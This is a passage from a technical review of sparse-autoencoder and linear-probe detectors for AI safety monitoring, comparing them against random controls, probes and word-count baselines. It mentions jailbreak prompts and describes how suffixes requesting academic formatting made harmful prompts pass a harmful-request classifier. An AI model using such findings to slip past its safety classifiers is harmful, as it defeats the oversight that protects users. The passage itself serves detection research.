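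The synthetic features were independent, unlike concepts in language. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) offers a more realistic test with correlated and hierarchical features. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types of autoencoder on it, TopK again did best. The average similarity between a true feature and its closest decoder vector was 0.64 or 0.83 for TopK, depending on how many latents were active, and between 0.31 and 0.50 for the others.

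Even imperfect SAEs learn something about the true directions. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tested this by running a slower, classical algorithm for finding sparse features from two starting points. It reports that with a trained TopK decoder, the algorithm began at a score of 0.87 for matching the true features and reached 0.94 within five rounds. From random directions, the algorithm began at 0.30 and needed about 50 rounds to reach 0.94.

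### Freezing half of the SAE

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three partly random versions:

- In the frozen decoder, each latent's direction stays at its random starting value, and only the encoder learns.
- In the frozen encoder, random weights determine when each latent is active, and only the decoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the encoder learns freely, but each decoder vector must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

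The researchers used three scores besides explained variance. For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 latents based on the passages that activated each one most, and a second copy used each label to predict which of 100 passages activated the latent. Sparse probing takes the latent that best separates two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures the accuracy of a classifier that uses only that latent. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can change one fact in the model's answers without changing others. For example, they process a prompt about Paris, replace some latent values with those for Tokyo, and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still answers that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at making the intended change and success at leaving other facts unchanged.

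In the headline results, the frozen versions scored 0.87 against 0.90 for trained SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Each frozen figure comes from the version that scored best on that measure, and no single version did that well on all three. The table gives averages over three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

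| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Guessing scores 0.5 on interpretability and on sparse probing. An edit that does nothing also scores about 0.5 on causal editing, because it fails to make the intended change but leaves every other fact alone. One frozen decoder on Llama-3-8B failed to train, explained none of the variance and scored 0.500 on sparse probing, yet it still scored 0.485 on causal editing. The ordinary frozen decoder's 0.554 in the table is therefore a poor score. On layer 19 of Gemma and on Llama, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on causal editing, so a comparison there can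 hardly show a difference.

The soft-frozen decoder, which supplies the headline figure for causal editing, is also less random than it sounds. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value consists of 0.8 times that value plus 0.6 times a direction at right angles to it, and training can set that second direction freely. The vector can therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a true feature, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random vector with 2,304 entries. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a vector has practically no chance of coming within 0.8 of any given feature, which is correct, but it can still learn a lot. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which caps the learned part at about 0.31. The causal editing score fell only to 0.681, so a fairly small learned part is enough for most of the effect.

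For a safety detector, the frozen encoder seems the most relevant null control. A detector built on an SAE uses only the latents' activity, which the encoder determines, and never uses the decoder. Here the trained SAE has a clear lead, with 0.721 against 0.638 for one latent and 0.849 against 0.731 for five. The interpretability results fit this too. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents had labels that scored above 0.7, while the soft-frozen decoder, whose encoder can learn, averaged 0.88. On this evidence trained SAEs pass their null control, though a random encoder that reaches 0.731 with five latents is a surprisingly strong opponent. (Whether they beat a linear probe on the raw activations is a separate matter.)

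Across two layers of Gemma, one layer of Llama and two types of SAE, the trained versions were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. They were better in all 30 on explained variance. Saying that the frozen versions matched the trained ones therefore overstates the result, although the 30 comparisons include some weak versions that the headline figures leave out.

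### Are the SAEs or the scores at fault?

If a random SAE scores nearly as well as a trained one, either training taught the SAE little or the score can't detect what it learned. The large gaps in explained variance show that training taught the SAEs something, though not necessarily the model's true features. The probing score is also suspect because, with 73,728 latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. The abstract of the paper's November 2026 revision concludes that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms", whereas the version listed by the machine-learning conference ICML says that current metrics cannot certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features. The ICML version's conclusion fits the evidence better.

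Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested the scores directly and found that some were worse than Korznikov and colleagues had suggested. Two standard scores measure how well researchers can remove a concept by deleting latents. With 500 latents deleted at a time, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer. On synthetic data, a perfect SAE, built from the true features, scored lower on one of the two than 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

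Sparse probing did better in Chanin's audit, where its rank correlation with true feature recovery on synthetic data reached 0.87 in the best case. But nearly every trained SAE exceeded 99% accuracy on the simplest tasks, even though the quality of their features varied widely. The scores are also noisy. Chanin scored a single SAE repeatedly on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B and found that two single-latent scores, each from one run, must differ by about 0.035 before the difference means much. The headline gap is 0.03. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces the noise, but a gap of this size is weak evidence in either direction.

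The frozen baseline has since been applied outside language. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) trained SAEs on vectors that summarise satellite images. In one dataset, 88% of the latents matched at most one of 20 concept groups, such as water or cropland, while a typical entry of the raw vectors matched 12. An SAE with a frozen random decoder had the same property, so it came from sparsity and not from the learned directions, although it would normally count as evidence that the SAE had separated the concepts. The trained SAEs left one-eighth as much variance unexplained as the frozen ones, which was the only one of the study's three criteria on which a learned decoder clearly helped.

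Of the scores evaluated in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026), only two reliably separated trained SAEs from untrained ones. One measures how well latents match annotated concepts. The other uses pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one, and tests whether the latents matched to "striped" switch on. The paper also subtracts an untrained SAE's matching score from the trained SAE's, because a larger set of latents produces more matches by chance. A deception latent could face a similar test with pairs of transcripts that differ only in whether the model is lying, although such pairs are much harder to make than the image pairs.

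A score can reject every random latent and still not prove that the labels it accepts are correct. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) studied SAEs trained on small Pythia models. The researchers linked each latent to the next word that it most strongly accompanied, and all 16 of their deliberately meaningless latents failed this test. They then removed each accepted latent's contribution from the model to see whether the model became worse at predicting that word specifically. It did for 45% of the accepted latents and 0.5% of comparable control latents. Trained latents therefore carry real causal information, but more than half of the labels that passed the first test failed the second. Some may have failed because the second test was insensitive rather than because the label was wrong.

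A latent may also disappear when someone retrains the SAE. Chanin cites Paulo and Belrose's earlier finding that only about 30% of features recur when the same SAE is trained from a different random start. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly defend SAEs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They report that the stable latents carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions, and that the unstable ones, though different each time, fall within the same broader regions of activation space. This defence helps a commitment that names a particular latent as its trigger only if that latent is stable, which a developer can check by training the SAE several times.

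## Do sparse-autoencoder detectors beat linear probes?

Usually they don't. When researchers have labelled examples of what they want to detect, a linear probe on the raw activations generally does at least as well as an SAE probe, even on examples unlike the training data. SAEs have done better at exposing flaws in the training examples, although simpler methods can find some of the same flaws.

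### Why researchers expected SAE probes to win

A linear probe on Gemma-2-9B has about 3,500 weights. With 100 training examples, many settings of those weights separate the two classes perfectly, and most of them rely partly on chance patterns in the sample. An SAE probe with 16 latents has only 16 weights and a constant. If each latent stands for a real concept, the SAE probe has fewer ways to fit chance patterns, and a person can read the latents' labels and remove any latents that look irrelevant.

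Suppose a developer wants to detect requests for help with violence, and the violent requests in the training set happen to be shorter than the harmless ones. A linear probe may learn a mixture of violence and shortness, and then miss long violent requests. An SAE might have one latent for violence and another for short texts, and a probe that used only the violence latent would still detect long violent requests.

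This works only if the SAE keeps the information that the probe needs. An SAE rebuilds the activation vector h as ĥ and leaves an error e = h − ĥ, so a linear probe's weighted sum splits into two parts:

w·h = w·ĥ + w·e

A classifier that works from the rebuilt activations loses whatever w·e contributed. Training an SAE makes e small on average, which favours the directions in which activations vary most. If the difference between violent and harmless requests accounts for 1% of the variance, an SAE that explains 85% of the variance could lose it completely. A linear probe can still find it, because training with labels can put a large weight on a small difference. A probe on a few latents discards even more, since it ignores all the other latents. (It isn't strictly weaker than a linear probe, though. A latent is inactive below a threshold, and a linear probe can't reproduce such a step.)

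### A test on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared sparse-autoencoder (SAE) detectors with linear probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. The tasks range from easy ones, such as telling whether a text contains the phrase "living room", to hard ones, such as telling whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. The main experiments used the last token's activations at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and SAEs that Google DeepMind had already released.

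To build an SAE probe, the researchers computed each latent's average activity on the positive training examples and on the negative ones. They kept the 16 or 128 latents with the largest difference and trained a logistic regression on them. These probes competed with five methods that use the raw activations:

- logistic regression, the standard linear probe;
- PCA regression, which first compresses the activations to their main directions of variation;
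- k-nearest neighbours, which gives a new example the majority label of the most similar training examples;
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees;
- a multilayer perceptron, which is a small neural network.

The team expected SAE probes to help most where a good linear probe is hard to learn, so they tested four such conditions: few training examples, one class much rarer than the other, some training labels flipped, and test examples that differed in kind from the training set, such as translations.

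They then asked what a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available. For each dataset, they picked the baseline with the best AUROC on validation data, which is labelled data held back from training, and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. They added the SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the procedure. The researchers call this the "quiver of arrows" approach, with each classifier as an arrow, and it yields a single number:

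gain = test AUROC of the pick from baselines and SAE probes − test AUROC of the pick from baselines only

In an invented example, logistic regression scores 0.91 on the validation data and 0.90 on the test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.93 and 0.88. The practitioner would pick the SAE probe and lose 0.02 on the test data. If the SAE probe had scored only 0.89 on the validation data, the practitioner would have picked logistic regression and the gain would have been zero. This evaluation therefore counts the loss when a high validation score misleads the practitioner. Comparing each method's best test result would hide that loss.

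SAE probes did not consistently improve the test score under any of the four difficulties. When training data was scarce, the procedure often picked an SAE probe, but mainly because several methods had perfect validation scores and Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of SAEs. Adding many SAE probes to the candidate methods also makes it more likely that one is selected because of a lucky validation score, which could put SAEs at a disadvantage. But the baselines also did better when the researchers directly compared the best SAE probe with the best baseline under normal conditions. On Llama-3.1-8B, SAE probes again gave no overall advantage, although they did better on a few datasets.

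The quiver picks one classifier per dataset instead of combining them, so it doesn't measure the benefit of adding an SAE probe that catches cases the linear probe misses. This limitation matters for safety. Using a single layer for every task may also hurt SAE probes more than linear probes, because a linear probe can add up all the signals at a layer where a concept is spread over many weak ones, which a probe on 16 latents can't do. However, the researchers partly used test scores to choose the SAE and the number of latents, which favoured the SAEs.

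An earlier version of the project favoured SAEs. In a post covering more than 60 datasets, Kantamneni and Engels reported that SAE probes beat the baselines in 27% of comparisons across training sets of different sizes, and in 35% of comparisons with fewer than 34 training examples. With 30% of the training labels flipped, SAE probes won on more than 40% of the datasets, though that experiment compared them only with ordinary logistic regression. They later added a notice to the post that their results had become "substantially more negative", and that SAE probes were not a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit.

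### A gain that came mostly from pooling

The most promising evidence for SAE probes came from Anthropic. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons, and found that SAE probes were sometimes slightly better than probes on raw activations. To use the whole prompt instead of only its last token, they took each latent's highest value across all tokens, a step called max-pooling. They also max-pooled the raw activations for comparison.

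Latents and raw activations were treated the same way, but taking the maximum over tokens suits latents much better. A latent's maximum indicates whether its concept occurred anywhere in the text, while the maximum of a single activation entry usually has no such meaning. Suppose a toy model has two activations, x₁ and x₂, and a concept is present at a token when x₁ − x₂ is at least 4. One text has the token activations (2, −2) and (0, 3), so the concept is present at its first token. Another has (2, 3) and (0, 0), so the concept is absent. Taking the maximum of each entry gives (2, 3) for both texts, so no probe on these maxima could tell them apart.

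Kantamneni and colleagues built a baseline that can pool without destroying this information. Their attention-pooled probe learns two vectors, q and v. The product h_t·q measures how relevant token t is, and h_t·v is the score of that token. The probe averages the token scores with weights that depend on relevance:

score = Σ_t a_t (h_t·v), where a_t = exp(h_t·q) / Σ_s exp(h_s·q)

With q = v = (1, −1), the tokens of the first toy text score 4 and −3. Almost all the weight falls on the first token, so the text scores about 4.0. The second text scores about −0.3, so the probe separates the two texts easily.

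On a random selection of the datasets, last-token SAE probes beat the last-token baselines 2.2% of the time. Max-pooling the SAE probes raised their win rate to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when SAE probes and baselines could each use either pooled or last-token versions. More than half of the max-pooled probes' wins therefore came from using the whole text, which a linear method can also do. For example, on a hate-speech dataset, last-token logistic regression scored 0.722, the best pooled SAE probe scored 0.788, and the attention-pooled baseline scored 0.812.

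These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins on the 46 datasets in the paper's detailed results (although its text mentions 60), so the drop from 19.6% to 8.7% is a difference of only five datasets. The direction of the change is therefore more reliable than its size. Kantamneni and colleagues also point out the same weakness in a 2025 study by Gallifant and colleagues, which reported that SAE probes won on safety-related text but let them use many tokens and the baselines only one.

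### A "living room" latent that failed in French

One of the 113 tasks is to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent, number 122774, does this almost perfectly on English text, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC falls to 0.64 on French translations of the test texts. When the researchers had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was more active on the English phrase than on any translation, and not active at all on the French one. Its automatic label mentions living rooms and parlors but not this limitation, so a user who trusted the label would expect the latent to work in French.

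The researchers tried to improve such probes by pruning latents. They had OpenAI's reasoning model o1 rank eight latents by how relevant their labels looked, then dropped the least relevant. This helped on two of the three tasks they show, but the improvement was tiny compared with the loss from changing the test set. On the "living room" task, the latent that o1 ranked last has a label about laboratory equipment, yet it had the highest AUROC of the eight in French, at 0.648.

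Kantamneni and Engels had seen the same failure in their earlier post. A latent that detected "control group" perfectly in English was inactive on the Spanish, German and French translations. They attribute this to the SAEs' training data, which was mostly English. A deception latent could have a similar gap if the SAE had rarely seen, say, the terse notes an AI agent writes to itself during training. Tests on ordinary English conversations would not reveal that gap.

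SAE probes can transfer well between languages, however. Bricken and colleagues translated one of their test sets into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, and encoded prompts in base64, which turns text into an unreadable string of letters and digits. The SAE probe scored 0.96 on this test and the raw-activation probe 0.90, a larger gap than on the untranslated prompts. For this test, they used an SAE trained on a mixture that was 90% biology, so it may have had better latents for the topic. The result comes from one dataset and has no margins of error, but it contradicts any general rule that SAE probes fail on unfamiliar formats.

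### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing something much closer to a safety detector. They trained probes on a chat version of Gemma-2-9B to recognise prompts in which the user wants help with something harmful. Harmful requests still counted as harmful if they included a jailbreak, which is text designed to make the model comply. The team also made the harmless prompts harder to classify by taking alarming prompts and changing the task to something innocent, such as counting the words.

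The out-of-distribution test used different prompts, different jailbreaks and different innocent tasks from the training set:

| | Training set | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | HarmBench (harmful) and Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), prompts that merely look toxic, and internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Three role-play prompts and a machine-generated suffix | Two others, known as "evil confidant" and "Pliny" |
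| Innocent tasks | Count the words; ignore one numbered instruction | Repeat in capitals; list synonyms |
| Examples | 4,046 | 3,850 |

The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training set and on held-out examples of the same kind, and 0.999 out of distribution. SAE probes with a single latent did much worse and couldn't fit even the training set. With about 20 latents, SAE probes were nearly perfect in distribution but clearly worse out of distribution. The researchers had predicted the opposite, that the SAE probes would generalise better.

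They suspected that the SAEs did worse because Google DeepMind had trained them on ordinary text and not on conversations. So they trained new SAEs on chat data and fine-tuned the old ones on it. Both helped about equally, but fine-tuning closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe.

The team also measured how much information the SAEs lose by training linear probes on the rebuilt activations ĥ instead of the originals. This lowered AUROC by about 0.002 on familiar examples, but out of distribution it lowered it by 0.048 with the original SAE and 0.039 with a fine-tuned one. With the original SAE, the drop from 0.999 to 0.951 means that the probe ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about one pair in 20, instead of about one in 1,000. The rebuilt activations evidently kept enough information to classify familiar prompts, but lost some of what the probe needed for new ones.

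The SAE probes did worse than the linear probe in this study, but the linear probe was almost perfect, so no SAE probe could have beaten it by a noticeable margin. Near-perfect detection of harmful requests also doesn't imply that a linear probe can detect a deceptive model, because the user's request appears in the text and researchers have plenty of labelled examples.

### Why the SAE probes transferred worse

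Smith and colleagues consider four explanations:

- "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts. Even a perfect SAE would then need many latents to express it.
- The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts only in a blurred form.
- Some of the relevant directions may be missing from the SAE, so the probe has to approximate them with other latents.
- The SAE may have latents for misleading cues that are just as clean as those for the real signal. A sparse probe would then have no reason to prefer the real signal.

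They guess that several of these causes contribute. Blurred or missing latents would be a reason to train better SAEs. If harmful intent doesn't reduce to a few concepts, the problem is more fundamental, because safety teams want to detect concepts like this. If misleading latents are the cause, a person could prune them. But the team had in effect already done so by using SAEs to clean the training data, which also improved the linear probe.

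Synthetic data helps separate these explanations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a linear probe for each of the 4,096 most common features in SynthSAEBench, where the researchers know exactly which features each data point contains. The probes had a mean F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases caught, and is 1 for a perfect detector.) Each target is a single basic feature, so the gap can't be due to complex concepts, and blurred or missing latents must account for at least some of it. The comparison favoured the probes, though, because they learned from two million labelled data points, while an SAE trains without labels.

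A reader of the DeepMind study objected that it scored detectors against human labels of what is harmful, while the model may use a slightly different concept. An SAE that captured the model's concept exactly would lose to a probe fitted to the human labels, but it might better predict what the model will do. The reader suggested testing detectors on the model's future behaviour, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt. The objection is somewhat relevant to safety commitments, since they are meant to prevent what the model might do. But a developer who writes "deception" into a commitment also has a human concept in mind, and a detector for a slightly different concept could trigger the commitment at the wrong times.

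Smith and colleagues announced that their team would give lower priority to fundamental research on SAEs. They say the probing results alone would not have justified this, and also cite Kantamneni and colleagues, Apollo Research's finding that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception, and negative results on other uses of SAEs, including those from AxBench, a benchmark for steering models. They argue that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat the baselines. They still regard SAEs as useful for exploring puzzling behaviour. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that SAEs are most promising where nobody has the labelled data that a probe requires.

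By the end of 2025, the change of direction had gone further. Nanda (2025) explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his DeepMind team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to testing methods on measurable tasks connected to specific safety goals. One of his examples is Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet detects that it is being evaluated, where simple activation steering worked better than more complex methods.

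### Finding flaws in the training data

The DeepMind team's linear probe might have done worse if an SAE had not helped expose a flaw in the data. Smith and colleagues looked at the SAE latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts in an early version of their dataset, and found that one of the best responded to question marks. All the harmful prompts were instructions, while some of the harmless ones were questions. A linear probe trained on that data could have scored well just by detecting questions, and would then have failed on harmful prompts phrased as questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before running the final comparison. They doubt they would have noticed the question marks using only linear probes, unless they had read through the data.

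Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset for telling AI-written text from human writing. The best latent for the task, with an AUROC of 0.82, was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human texts more often ended with a space. But the researchers could reach the same conclusion without an SAE, by running their logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text and seeing that it also scored highest on punctuation.

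Their other example is CoLA, a widely used collection of sentences that linguists have marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text often didn't match the official labels, and in these cases the labels often looked wrong. For example, it was active on "He will can go", which CoLA lists as grammatical. The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the official label in 25% of cases. CoLA's creators had earlier found that linguistics students disagreed with 13% of the labels, so the models may have been too strict. Kantamneni and Engels also noticed that the models' verdicts depended on how the question was worded.

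On the sentences that the models flagged as mislabelled, the single latent was more accurate than an SAE probe with 128 latents, which was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. A classifier with one input has little room to learn the wrong labels, which would explain this ranking. Over all the sentences, however, the methods were about equally accurate against the corrected labels, so the latent must have done worse than the others on the correctly labelled sentences. A linear probe trained on the flawed labels also flagged many of the bad sentences, including "An example of these substances be tobacco", which was among the top five for both methods.

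The best evidence that SAEs can find something a simple method misses comes from Bricken and colleagues. In their synthetic training data, prompts that requested academic formatting, such as a word count or italic headings, were mostly harmless, so the classifiers had learned to treat these requests as a sign of harmlessness. The researchers discovered this through an SAE latent. They wrote three suffixes that activated the latent and attached each one to 300 harmful prompts. Both the SAE probe and the raw-activation probe now classified almost all of the 900 altered prompts as harmless.

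They tried the same with the raw activations that counted most towards "harmless". These led them to polite phrases such as "Thanks so much for your help!", which fooled the classifiers far less often. So the SAE helped them find a serious weakness in a linear probe that they didn't find by looking at the probe's individual inputs. Running the whole probe over unrelated text, as Kantamneni and colleagues later did with their AI-text classifier, would have been a stronger alternative. That might have turned up academic formatting too, but it shows only the probe's overall response. An SAE splits that response into parts, which helps if the misleading cue is only the second or third most important.

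Latents' labels can be wrong, so inspecting them in this way still requires care. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another, labelled as responding to mathematical or programming notation, separated texts by length. It reached an AUROC of at least 0.988 on three news-topic datasets, so those tasks were partly tests of length.

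This suggests using a linear probe as the safety trigger and an SAE to audit the probe's training data. The probe takes less compute than an SAE detector and is usually more accurate. If the audit finds that a latent for fictional dialogue separates the honest and deceptive training examples, the developer can add honest fiction and deceptive non-fiction before training the probe.

### Newer SAEs and detectors in real products

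SAE designs have changed quickly, so results from early 2025 could be out of date. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better as probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces another design. On the probing tasks in SAEBench, the most common set of SAE tests, the new design beat existing SAEs at both layers and both sparsity levels tested. On Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, the improvement was only marginal. A developer who saw only the SAEBench scores would have expected a larger benefit than the broader test supports.

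The 113-dataset test may also miss small improvements in newer SAEs. Even sae-probes, the most reliable score in Chanin's audit, could not easily distinguish variants of the same design. An improvement large enough to beat linear probes should be easier to detect.

SAE probes also do worse on unfamiliar data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) examines classifiers that recognise malicious prompts, including jailbreaks. SAE probes scored about 8 percentage points lower on datasets held out entirely from training than in ordinary tests within a single dataset. Other kinds of probe can drop in the same way, so this doesn't show that SAE probes are worse than linear ones. It does mean that a good score on one collection of jailbreaks overstates how well an SAE probe will do on another.

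The clearest success in a real product is in detecting personal data. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes SAE probes that detect names, addresses and similar information for the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. The developers trained the probes on synthetic data and found that they carried over to real data much better than other probes did, which is the advantage researchers had originally hoped for. Personal data may be an unusually suitable target, because SAE probes tend to do best when one latent closely matches the task, and a name or phone number, unlike deception, is a specific, recognisable thing in the text.

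Goodfire also reports that the SAE probes cost 15 to 500 times less than asking a language model to judge each text, with comparable performance. Most of that saving presumably comes from using a probe instead of a language model, since a linear probe on the raw activations costs no more than one that needs an SAE. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result. However, according to the notes for *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, an interview with Goodfire's Myra Deng and Mark Bissell, classifiers on raw activations sometimes outperform SAE features at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data.

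*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes an Anthropic defence against jailbreaks that uses a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4, with the activations from all layers joined into one long vector. The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Fewer attacks got past it than past a very small language model trained as a classifier, and it almost matched a classifier built on a larger model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Averaging the probe's score with that of a small classifier gave better results than a combination of text classifiers alone that used more compute. These results show that a linear probe can be good enough for serious use and can improve on a text classifier when the two are combined. They don't compare the probe with SAEs, so they can't show that an SAE probe would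 have done worse.

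## Do they beat prompting or counting words?

SAE detectors mostly don't beat prompting or counting words, and linear probes beat these baselines only by small margins. If a baseline works as well as a detector, the detector may be picking up only what is already plain from the text.

The main evidence comes from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests methods on concept detection (telling whether a text contains a given concept) and steering (making a model write about that concept). SAEs did badly at both tasks.

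### How AxBench tests detection

The 500 concepts for each layer are labels from Gemma Scope, the set of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) gives examples such as "references to debugging processes and tools" and "terms related to root in mathematical contexts". Using these labels should favour SAEs, because each concept is one that an SAE latent supposedly represents.

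Language models wrote the texts. Each concept has 144 training examples, half of which contain the concept, and a test set of 72 split the same way. The benchmark also uses hard negatives, which contain a word related to the concept but use it in another sense. For the concept of mathematical roots, a hard negative might be about tree roots. Wu and colleagues tested layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B.

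The simplest method that uses activations is difference-in-means, the unfitted kind of probe that Moustafa and colleagues also tried. With h⁺ and h⁻ for activations from texts with and without the concept, it sets:

w = (1/n₊) Σ h⁺ − (1/n₋) Σ h⁻

A text's score is the highest value of h·w among its tokens. Suppose a toy model has two activations, which average (4, 1) with the concept and (1, 1) without it. Then w is the difference, (3, 0). If a text has two tokens with activations (1, 5) and (3, 0), the tokens score 3 and 9, so the text scores 9. This method doesn't fit any parameters, so it is less likely than logistic regression to pick up chance patterns in 144 examples.

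The bag-of-words baseline ignores the activations. It counts how often each word v occurs in the text, written c_v, and trains a classifier on the counts:

score = σ(Σ_v u_v c_v + b)

Training sets a weight u_v for each word. Word order makes no difference, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same score.

Wu and colleagues used SAEs in two ways. The plain version uses the latent whose verbal label supplied the concept. The other, SAE-A, uses the latent with the highest AUROC on the 144 training examples. The prompted classifier gets only a description of the concept. The AUROCs below are from Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard*. "2B, 10" means layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B.

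| Method | Labelled examples? | 2B, 10 | 2B, 20 | 9B, 20 | 9B, 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | Yes | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| ReFT-r1 | Yes | 0.952 | 0.965 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.938 |
| Prompted classifier | No | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.943 | 0.929 |
| SAE-A | Yes | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 | 0.917 |
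| Bag-of-words | Yes | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.914 |
| Plain SAE | No | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 | 0.695 |

(ReFT-r1 is Wu and colleagues' own method, which learns one direction per concept for both detection and steering.)

The fairest comparisons are between methods that had the same information. Without labelled examples, the prompted classifier scored 0.929 and the plain SAE 0.695. With labelled examples, difference-in-means and the linear probe beat SAE-A by about 0.025, which agrees with the comparisons on other datasets. The linear probe's average lead over the prompted classifier comes entirely from the smaller model, so it is less secure than it looks. On Gemma-2-9B, the prompted classifier was slightly ahead at both layers.

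Two methods related to saliency maps, integrated gradients and input × gradient, came last with averages of 0.426 and 0.246, both worse than guessing. Reversing the input × gradient scores would give 0.754, better than the plain SAE, but nobody would know to reverse them without labelled examples.

Half of the test texts contain the concept, a much higher share than a safety team would face. The code for Stanford NLP's *AxBench* therefore includes a second test with 100 negatives for every positive. The change doesn't systematically affect AUROC, but for a detector that catches 90% of positives and wrongly flags 10% of negatives, the share of alarms that are correct falls from 9 in 10 to 1 in 12. A lead of 0.01 or 0.02 in average AUROC is weak evidence of which method would do better when positives are this rare.

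### Most of the SAE's deficit came from the verbal labels

Choosing latents with labelled examples raised the SAE's average from 0.695 to 0.917, closing about 90% of its gap to difference-in-means. So the SAE did contain a useful latent for most concepts, but the verbal label was a poor way to find it.

Verbal labels are often too broad, which could produce a score like 0.695. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a latent that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the sample passages, the label may mention only "Tom", and the usual check will still give it a perfect score because the check uses the same kind of passages. The paper also tests labels on latents whose true trigger can be written as an exact text pattern. About half the labels were nearly perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying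 degrees.

Suppose a label is too broad in this way, so that the latent is active in only 40% of the texts that fit the label and in none of the others. It ranks those 40% correctly and ties on the other 60%, and a tie counts as half:

AUROC = 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70

This is almost exactly the plain SAE's average. But the average would be the same if 40% of the latents were perfect and 60% were useless, and the leaderboard doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

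Labels are often ambiguous too. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalysed 722 hand-labelled latents and found that 82.1% shared their label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", was given to 101 latents. Some of this overlap is harmless, since those 101 come from 18 layers and a model may well represent plurals in many places. But someone who searches for a "deceit" latent may find several and be unable to tell from the labels which one to monitor.

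A developer therefore shouldn't write a latent into a commitment based only on its label. It should first test the latent on labelled examples, as SAE-A does. But a developer with such examples could also train a linear probe, which would probably do better. Generating the examples costs less than a cent per concept in this case, but examples of a model's real deceptions would be much harder to get.

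### Why a word counter does so well

The bag-of-words classifier averaged 0.914, and the best method, difference-in-means, averaged 0.942. Chance is 0.5, so counting words achieved about 94% of the best method's improvement over guessing. SAE-A beat the bag-of-words classifier in two of the four settings and lost to it in the other two. The linear probe beat it in all four, by 0.015 to 0.031.

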